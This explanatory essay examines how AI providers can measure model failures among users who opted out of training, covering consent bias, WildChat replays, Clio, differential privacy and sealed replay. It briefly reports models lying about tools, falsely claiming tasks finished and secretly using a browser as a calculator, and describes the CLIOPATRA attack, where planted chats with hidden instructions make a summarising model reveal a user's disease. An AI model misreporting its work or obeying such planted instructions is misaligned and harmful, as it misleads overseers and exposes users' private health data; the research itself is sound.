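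OpenAI doesn't expect its replay to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. When Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed they would notice one only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for several new kinds at once. Even with 700,000 conversations, their detection threshold was about 3 per 100,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

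More data cures this problem, but it has no effect on the bias. In the example with a measured rate of 10 and a true rate of 19, larger samples would give these results:

| Included conversations tested | Failures expected | Approximate 95% range, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 4 to 16 |
| 1 million | 100 | 8 to 12 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 9.4 to 10.6 |

The range narrows toward 10 but never includes the true rate. A provider with ten million conversations would be the most confident in its estimate, but the estimate would be just as wrong.

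OpenAI's study can't show how large this bias is in practice, because Williams and colleagues didn't measure *r_out*. The real-world rates they checked their forecasts against came from the same filtered traffic as the forecasts, and they acknowledge that their estimates best represent that traffic. The model could misbehave half as often or ten times as often with excluded users, and the paper's accuracy figures would be the same.

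### Who opts out

Estimating the bias requires some idea of how many people opt out and how their conversations differ. Surveys give a rough answer to the first question. In mid-2024, only 14.1% of the regular users in Grosse and Ebert's survey knew that they could opt out of training, and 76.5% weren't sure. People are unlikely to use a setting they don't know about, so the share of British users who had opted out was probably well below the 30% in the example. It may have risen since, particularly at Anthropic, which asked every existing user to choose in 2025.

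People can keep sensitive conversations out of an evaluation by deleting them, as well as by opting out of training. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, and asked each about four of nine privacy controls. Of those asked about the training opt-out, 14% had used it for such conversations, while 46% of those asked about deletion had deleted emotionally sensitive chats. A deleted chat is usually gone before it could be replayed in a later evaluation, so counting only opt-outs would understate how much of this material is missing.

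One survey participant liked chats that leave no history because they suit "temporary spirals", moments of distress the participant wouldn't want to be reminded of. If many people use them that way, OpenAI's rule against testing on Temporary Chats excludes some of the conversations in which a bad answer would do the most harm. The study's 20 categories include self-harm, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and reinforcing delusions. *r_out* seems most likely to exceed *r_in* in these three categories, although one survey answer is weak evidence for that.

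Some users edit their conversations instead of excluding them. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small interview study, four participants opted out of training. Another was happy to share because they had already removed most of the important details. Replaying that participant's chat would test the new model on the edited version. If the user with the blood-pressure tablets had blanked out her drug's name, her chat could enter the test set but would not show whether the model knows that drug's interactions.

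The difference could also be in the opposite direction. People who understand privacy settings may be programmers who mostly ask about code, so a model might produce less harmful content for them than for everyone else. *r_out* could then be lower than *r_in* for self-harm and higher for false statements about tools, so a provider would need a separate estimate for each kind of failure.

### Consent bias in medical research

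Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. They can sometimes compare patients who consented with patients who didn't, because a hospital or disease register holds basic facts about both. Chatbot providers lack this advantage.

The review by de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, covers 15 studies in which researchers wanted to reuse patients' records. One of these studied a breast cancer register in New Zealand, where patients had to agree before researchers could use their data. Among patients who consented, 3% had cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. Among those who didn't, the figure was 13%. About one patient in ten didn't consent, so the formula gives

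```
0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 13% = 4%
```

Researchers who used only the consenting patients would have understated the most serious form of the disease by a quarter. The ratio between the two groups is about 4.3. Its closeness to the invented ratio of 4 in the chatbot example is a coincidence, but it shows that differences of this size occur.

Macleod and Watt (2008), in *The impact of consent on observational research*, returned to a smaller study of breast cancer care for affluent and deprived women. They had read the medical records without needing consent, and had asked for it only later, before sending out a questionnaire. When they repeated the analysis with only the women who had consented, the data no longer included any woman whose cancer was locally advanced or had spread by the time she sought treatment. Here *r_in* is zero, and the researchers could recognise this only because they had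 the full records.

Consent requirements sometimes exclude healthier patients more than sicker ones. For *REPRESENT*, a Swiss hospital wrote to 44,819 former patients asking for consent, and 23% signed. Those who signed were older, with a median age of 54 against 44, and more of them had other illnesses. A long illness may give people a reason to support research, or just more contact with the hospital. Nobody could have worked out the direction of the bias just from knowing that some people hadn't signed.

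The default affects how many people take part, and which people. In the one study in the review that tried both methods on parents of vaccinated children, 21% consented when they had to opt in and 95.6% when they had to opt out. de Man and colleagues conclude that opting in produces more bias, though they found only two studies of opting out. *Ethical issues in implementation research* describes a trial with patients who had angina, a heart condition. Of those who had to opt in, 38% came to the clinic, compared with 50% of those who had to opt out, and the opt-out patients who came were in poorer health. The patients were assigned at random, so the difference came from the method of asking.

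That is mildly reassuring about consumer chatbots, since most of them include people's conversations by default. A person in a crisis who never thinks about settings stays in the data. In medical research, she might be left out. According to *Selection bias in clinical stroke trials depending on ability to consent*, patients who couldn't consent had had more severe strokes and were more likely to die. By contrast, OpenAI excludes business customers' data unless they choose to share it, so any test on business conversations would draw on the few organisations that volunteered.

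The comparison with medicine is limited in two ways. Patients usually decide about a particular study or hospital, while a chatbot user chooses one setting for everything she will ever type. The medical studies also mostly measure who the patients are and how ill they are, whereas a chatbot test measures the model's behaviour, which may vary less between users than health does between patients.

### Public conversations as a substitute

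A provider could avoid its users' private chats by replaying public ones, such as those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models and explicitly agreed that researchers could publish the anonymised transcripts. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answer 100,000 of these conversations and used the results to forecast the models' behaviour in real use. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

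That is a fairly small loss for conversations that are two or three years old and come from different people. It suggests that how often a model misbehaves in ordinary chat doesn't depend very strongly on whose chats the provider uses. But WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published, which makes them nearly the opposite of people who opt out. Even if WildChat predicts behaviour towards consenting ChatGPT users, neither group necessarily represents those who refuse.

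*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI's companion post to the paper, reports that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large in six categories as in the others. Sheahan and Carroll single out these six as closest to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. Examples are lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task.

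The paper and the post give different figures for what looks like the same experiment:

| | Paper | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour | 2.5 times | 3.6 times |
| The same, when the grader can't see the model's reasoning | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the two additional models. The post's list of categories also adds biological risks and leaves out awareness of being evaluated and sexual content involving minors.

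The typical agentic forecast can't have been wrong by a factor of 37, because the average error was only a factor of 3.6 across all eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in the post, six of which are agentic. Across all categories, 95% of forecasts fell within about 11 times the real rate. A few enormous misses probably dominate the figure of 37, which the post describes as a comparison of "raw" errors. The 3.6 comes from a kind of average that gives such misses less weight.

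Even so, WildChat is a poor test for agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll also checked their forecasts against ChatGPT conversations, few of which involve long tasks with tools, so WildChat might be a worse guide to Codex than to ChatGPT.

Public data also goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more from week to week under one model than when the next model arrived, and they suggest using the most recent conversations available. A provider that relied on volunteers would therefore have to keep recruiting them. WildChat can still be useful despite its age. When GPT-5.1 answered WildChat conversations, it showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never behaved that way.

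### What stress tests can cover instead

A provider might reply that the lost coverage hardly matters, because the failures it most needs to prevent are rare and severe, and developers use stress tests to look for those. For example, an expert can ask a model for help with a poison and try a hundred variations of the request to see whether any works, without using a real user's chat.

That reply is largely right about the worst dangers. OpenAI itself considers traditional tests better than replay for rare, severe risks, and a replay of a million consenting users' chats would probably miss a one-in-ten-million disaster whether or not anyone had opted out. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) presents Deployment Simulation as one method alongside fixed sets of tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

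There is also some evidence that invented conversations can rank models about as well as real ones. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, the two methods agreed on 53 of 55 pairwise comparisons. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that carries over to high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is little evidence about rare disasters. They also worried that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out favouritism because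 o3 is also an OpenAI model.

Stress tests also depend on user data. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes its hardest test conversations as representative of challenging examples from production, meaning real use of its products. For GPT-6 Astra, it used difficult requests from production and attacks by human testers. If a purpose limit covers evaluation, it applies to these collections as much as to replayed conversations. It may affect them more, because developers pick each conversation for what went wrong in it, and the people involved may have had good reason to opt out.

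Testers who write their own prompts can cover only failures that somebody has thought of. A pharmacist could easily write a question about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets, but it is much less likely that anyone would have tested whether a model secretly used its browser as a calculator. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI's automated search of replayed conversations would have found this behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, though they ran the search after the release and the fault was fairly common.

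A stress test can show that a model is capable of giving dangerous advice about a drug, and developers can then fix the problem without knowing how many people would have received that advice. But the test can't measure *r_out*, the rate at which the model fails people who opted out. To measure that, a provider has to use those people's conversations, or conversations known to resemble them.

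## Evaluating on restricted conversations without exposing or keeping them

To learn how its next model treats the people it excludes from testing, a provider can recruit some of them to a panel. It can also use their chats without letting anyone read them, by summarising the chats in bulk, generating artificial chats that resemble them, or replaying them on protected hardware.

| Method | What comes out | What it needs | What it misses |
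|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting panel | Whole chats, for the agreed tests | Recruitment, and perhaps payment | People who would never join |
| Aggregate analysis | Topic descriptions and totals | Software that reads every sampled chat | Rare topics, and how a new model would answer |
| Private synthetic text | Invented chats | Random noise and a great many users | Unusual details |
| Sealed replay | Failure counts | Attested hardware and a fixed grader | What went wrong in each failure |

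### Panels that agree to testing only

Panel members would let the provider test on their chats but not train on them. WildChat's contributors agreed to have their transcripts published. Panel members would give up less privacy because their chats would go only to test software, so the panel might attract people who would never have joined WildChat. The most useful recruits would be users who have already refused training, because they are most similar to the people the tests miss.

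Sheahan and Carroll urge AI companies to build open collections of conversations shared with users' consent, and to check them against private deployment data. This check would show how well such a collection predicts each kind of failure in deployment, but only for users whose chats the company may use for the comparison.

No panel will match the whole service. Stratified sampling helps by dividing conversations into groups and recruiting enough from each. Weighting corrects whatever mismatch remains. Suppose sensitive chats make up 25% of all conversations but only 10% of a panel's:

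| | Share of panel | Share of service | Weight | Failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chats | 90% | 75% | 0.83 | 10 |
| Sensitive chats | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 50 |

```
unweighted:  0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × 50 = 14
weighted:    0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20
```

The weighted figure is right only if panel members' sensitive chats go wrong as often as everyone else's. If the people with the worst problems never join panels, the true rate for sensitive chats across the service could be higher than the panel's. At 80 per 100,000, for example, the overall rate would be 27.5, and the panel's own data would not reveal the error.

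Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few sensitive chats have to represent many. In this example, 100,000 weighted conversations give an estimate about as precise as 53,000 conversations in the right proportions. Recruiting more people with sensitive chats at the start avoids this loss of precision.

The provider also has to know that sensitive chats make up 25% of the service, which it can't learn from the panel. It could weight the panel by facts it already holds for running the product, such as a chat's length or whether it has an attachment. But to weight by subject, it would have to count the subjects of the chats it has promised not to test on.

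Businesses can also volunteer their data. Under OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the owner of an eligible organisation's account can share traffic from all its projects or only from selected ones. In return, OpenAI gives some organisations up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and up to ten million on its smaller ones. It also runs up to seven free evaluations a week for those that share their evaluation data.

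This panel has obvious gaps. OpenAI asks participants not to include sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, and it doesn't offer input-and-output sharing to Enterprise or zero-retention customers. The free tokens don't cover tool use, so they give companies little reason to share agentic work, which WildChat also lacks. A company that would allow testing but not training can't take part, because one permission covers both. When the pharmacy chain turns on sharing, it confirms to OpenAI that it has the necessary permissions, but the woman asking about her tablets may never have heard of the setting.

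### How Clio summarises chats

Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying how people use Claude, counts subjects without showing analysts the chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. Clio takes a random sample of conversations. A small Claude model answers a question about each one, such as what the user wants, and leaves out names and other identifying details.
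2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster, along with similar summaries from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
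6. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to explore.

Clio might summarize the medication chat as "the user wants to know whether a common painkiller is safe with blood-pressure medicine", then place it in a cluster of several hundred chats about drug interactions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. In a test on nearly 20,000 synthetic chats with known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category.

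Tamkin and colleagues measured privacy with a model that scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), and treated 3 or more as acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% after the first summary. None of the final cluster descriptions scored below 4. The scoring model was right 98% of the time on a separate set of examples, so it could have missed a rare leak.

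Anthropic has used Clio to test its safety classifiers. The company had Claude rate how concerning conversations were and compared the ratings with what the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, but they often wrongly flagged job applications. A provider would want to find these kinds of errors in excluded chats.

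Clio describes past conversations, though, so it can't show how an unreleased model would answer. For that, developers have to write new test questions based on the clusters. According to the entry *Clio* in an unofficial index to the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, usage clusters informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in one test of that model's preferences. Questions written this way cover what people ask about, but they lack the odd phrasing and half-explained circumstances of real chats. Clio also misses rare events because it is designed to discard small clusters.

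### Whose chats Clio reads

Clio has very likely processed chats from people who never agreed to have them used for training. The 2024 study sampled a million conversations at random from Claude's free and Pro users, excluding business customers, when Anthropic didn't train on consumer chats unless users chose to allow it. Tamkin and colleagues rely on the part of Anthropic's privacy policy that permits analysis of aggregated, anonymised interactions, and don't mention filtering by the training setting. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* doesn't mention an opt-out.

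In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations and received only clusters and totals. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the coding sessions came from users who had opted in to model improvement, but it mentions no such condition for the ordinary Claude chats that Stanford and Oxford studied. Anthropic may have applied the same condition to those chats, but a user who has refused training can't assume it did.

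The safety version of Clio skips the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small group of authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts. Anthropic has used it to find and ban networks of automated accounts. An aggregate tool can therefore expose individuals if its operator changes a few settings.

### Whether the summaries leak

For the 2026 release, Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters, $1,000 in Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify users. The researchers identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially.

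In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) planted chats, which the auditors hadn't tried. Their attacker knows a target's age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn her disease. If Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 chats, the attacker plants 49 that resemble hers. The cluster then survives only if her chat joins it. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to name the disease.

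The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with invented medical chats mixed into 1,000 real ones from WildChat. With Claude models, the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. A more cautious version gave an answer for only 17% of targets, but every answer was right. In a sample of 100,000 chats, with five symptoms known, the cautious version still succeeded against 2% of targets.

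Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward. It announces the sampling period only after a study is over, and the planted chats would have to be picked at random from an enormous volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn a study's design in advance, and that attackers already run large numbers of automated conversations. For now, Anthropic seems to be right that the practical risk to a typical user is low. But the protection depends on attackers being unable to plant enough chats, and it may weaken as automated accounts get cheaper.

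### Differential privacy and synthetic messages

Differential privacy replaces that kind of judgement with a mathematical limit. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let *M* be the randomised program that analyses them. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

```
P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S]
```

The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on any one person. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the medication chat is in the data can end up at most 73% sure if ε is 1. If ε is 8, there is almost no limit, because they can end up as much as 99.97% sure.

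Tamkin and colleagues didn't apply differential privacy to Clio because it is difficult to use with free-form descriptions. Urania, a system from Google researchers, avoids this difficulty by selecting keywords with differential privacy and having a model write each description from the keywords alone. The descriptions lose detail, since a word that only a few people use will rarely be selected.

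Apple avoids collecting the text in the first place. In April 2025 it described a way of improving its email features without reading anyone's email:

1. A language model writes a large number of short messages on everyday subjects.
2. Apple sends embeddings of these messages to some devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics.
3. Each device compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
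4. The device reports its choice with random noise. Apple can see which messages are popular overall but not which one any particular device picked.
5. Apple uses the popular messages, or variations on them, as training or test data.

A chatbot provider could run a similar poll over stored chats. The medication chat might count as a vote for an invented question about painkillers and heart medicine. The test set would then contain that question but none of the user's own words. Removing her vote would hardly change the question's chance of being chosen.

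Noise added on each device hides rare subjects, however. In a simpler poll, each device answers a yes-or-no question truthfully three times in four and gives the opposite answer otherwise, which makes ε about 1.1. If 10% of people have asked about drug interactions, 30% of the answers will be "yes":

```
0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.30
estimated share = (0.30 - 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.10
```

Ten thousand devices are enough to estimate this share to within about two percentage points. But if only one person in 10,000 raises a subject, the poll would need about 300 million devices to get the margin of error down to the size of the share itself. With truthful answers, it would need about 40,000. A provider that already holds the chats on its servers can add the noise once, to the final total, and lose much less accuracy.

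Another approach is to fine-tune a model on the real chats while limiting each one's effect on the weights and adding noise, then have the model write new chats. Yue and colleagues did this with business reviews in a 2023 paper, *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*. With the privacy parameter ε set to 4, classifiers trained on the artificial reviews predicted star ratings about four percentage points less accurately than classifiers trained on real ones. That loss is modest, but a star rating depends on words that thousands of reviewers use, whereas a dangerous drug interaction may depend on one unusual detail of the kind the noise is meant to hide.

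This approach also requires training a model on the chats. A user who has refused training has refused this use too, no matter how small ε is, so polling is the better choice for her chat.

### A replay that releases only counts

A provider could measure failures among excluded users directly by replaying their chats inside an attested environment, on hardware that proves which program it is running. The candidate model would answer each chat there, a grading model would check the answers, and only the totals would leave. The rules might look like this:

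```
may read:    excluded chats, one per user
runs:        candidate model, fixed grader (both measured)
may leave:   number of chats tested
             failures in each category, with noise
refuse if:   fewer than 100,000 chats
             privacy budget already spent
keep:        nothing else
```

This is still a design. The closest systems in use serve other purposes, such as Google's private topic counts for its transcription app. OpenAI built Private Safety Processing to look for misuse across a customer's interactions, not to test unreleased models.

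For chats under zero retention, the provider would have to run the replay while the original request was still in memory. It couldn't replay the same chats later on a new model, so to compare the old and new models on them, it would have to run both at that time.

Counts can still give away more than they seem to:

- **Small groups.** If only one tested chat mentions a rare drug, a count for that drug describes one person.
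- **Subtraction.** Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, reported as 70% low frustration and 29% medium. The remaining one must be high. Running a test with and without one user's chat exposes her in the same way.
- **Loaded questions.** A grader asked whether the user is a particular named woman on blood-pressure tablets would turn a failure count into a search.
- **Repetition.** If each run adds fresh noise, an analyst can repeat the run and average the noise away.

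Differential privacy deals with most of this if the environment keeps a running total of ε and stops answering queries when the total reaches a set limit. Suppose it tests 300,000 excluded chats and 120 fail. With ε at 1, the noise in that count is typically about 1.4, much less than the chance variation of about 11 expected in a count that size. Splitting the same ε across 20 categories raises the noise in each to about 28, which is tolerable for common failures but too large for the counts of rare ones to be useful. Averaging 100 runs with ε at 1 each would cut the noise to about 0.14 but bring the total ε to 100, and the environment should stop answering long before that.

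The harder problem is that nobody can read the conversations to see what went wrong. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, this made it hard to catch errors when badly worded questions sorted conversations into misleading categories. Questions that had worked on WildChat sometimes failed on Claude conversations. Also, if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, the answer will always name one, even if the model behaved well.

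A sealed replay would have the same weakness. If it showed four times as many failures among excluded users, the model might be treating them worse, or the grader might be misreading the way they write. The provider could check the grader on a panel recruited from people who had opted out, so the two methods are more useful together than alone. The provider would also need the panel to find out how to fix the model.

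### Whether counting failures respects a refusal

All of these methods except the panel use chats from people who haven't agreed to that use. Clio reads them, the poll compares them with invented messages, and the sealed replay tests a model on them. If a purpose limit forbids evaluation, each of these uses breaks it, even with small totals or a low ε. The user asked the provider not to use her chat for testing, but the provider can prove only that nobody saw it. The Imperial College audit has the same limitation. Anthropic's threat model covers what outsiders could learn from the published data, but not the company's own handling and internal use of chats.

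A provider can be stricter and exclude users who have opted out even when it publishes only aggregate rates, as OpenAI did in its replay study.

A provider could reply that measuring safety in aggregate is a compatible purpose. The GDPR's exception for statistics supports this. Under Recital 162, statistical results are aggregate data that nobody uses for decisions about a particular person. A failure rate from a sealed replay and a cluster from the research version of Clio both fit that description well. The safety version of Clio doesn't, because Anthropic uses it to act against individual accounts.

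There is also a good moral argument for the reply. If opted-out users bring the model harder problems, they have the most to gain from someone measuring how it treats them. A test that reveals nothing about any of them is a small burden in exchange for that benefit.

But the statistics rule doesn't give a provider all the permission it needs. Article 21(6) lets people object to statistical processing for reasons relating to their own situation, unless the processing is necessary for a task in the public interest. The medication chat also contains health data, which needs a separate justification under Article 9. If a company relies on Article 9's justification for statistics, that justification must be based on EU or national law. Processing data for a legally compatible purpose can still break a contract or a promise on a settings page.

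Whether a sealed replay is acceptable should therefore depend on what the provider told the user. If it promised only not to train on her chat and disclosed that it counts failures across all chats, a sealed replay is defensible. If it promised to use the chat only to answer her, it should leave her out of the count or ask her first. It could offer a separate setting that allows automated testing in which no person reads the chat and only totals are kept. Some people who refuse training would probably agree to that, and the provider could then directly measure how the model treats users who opt out for the first time.
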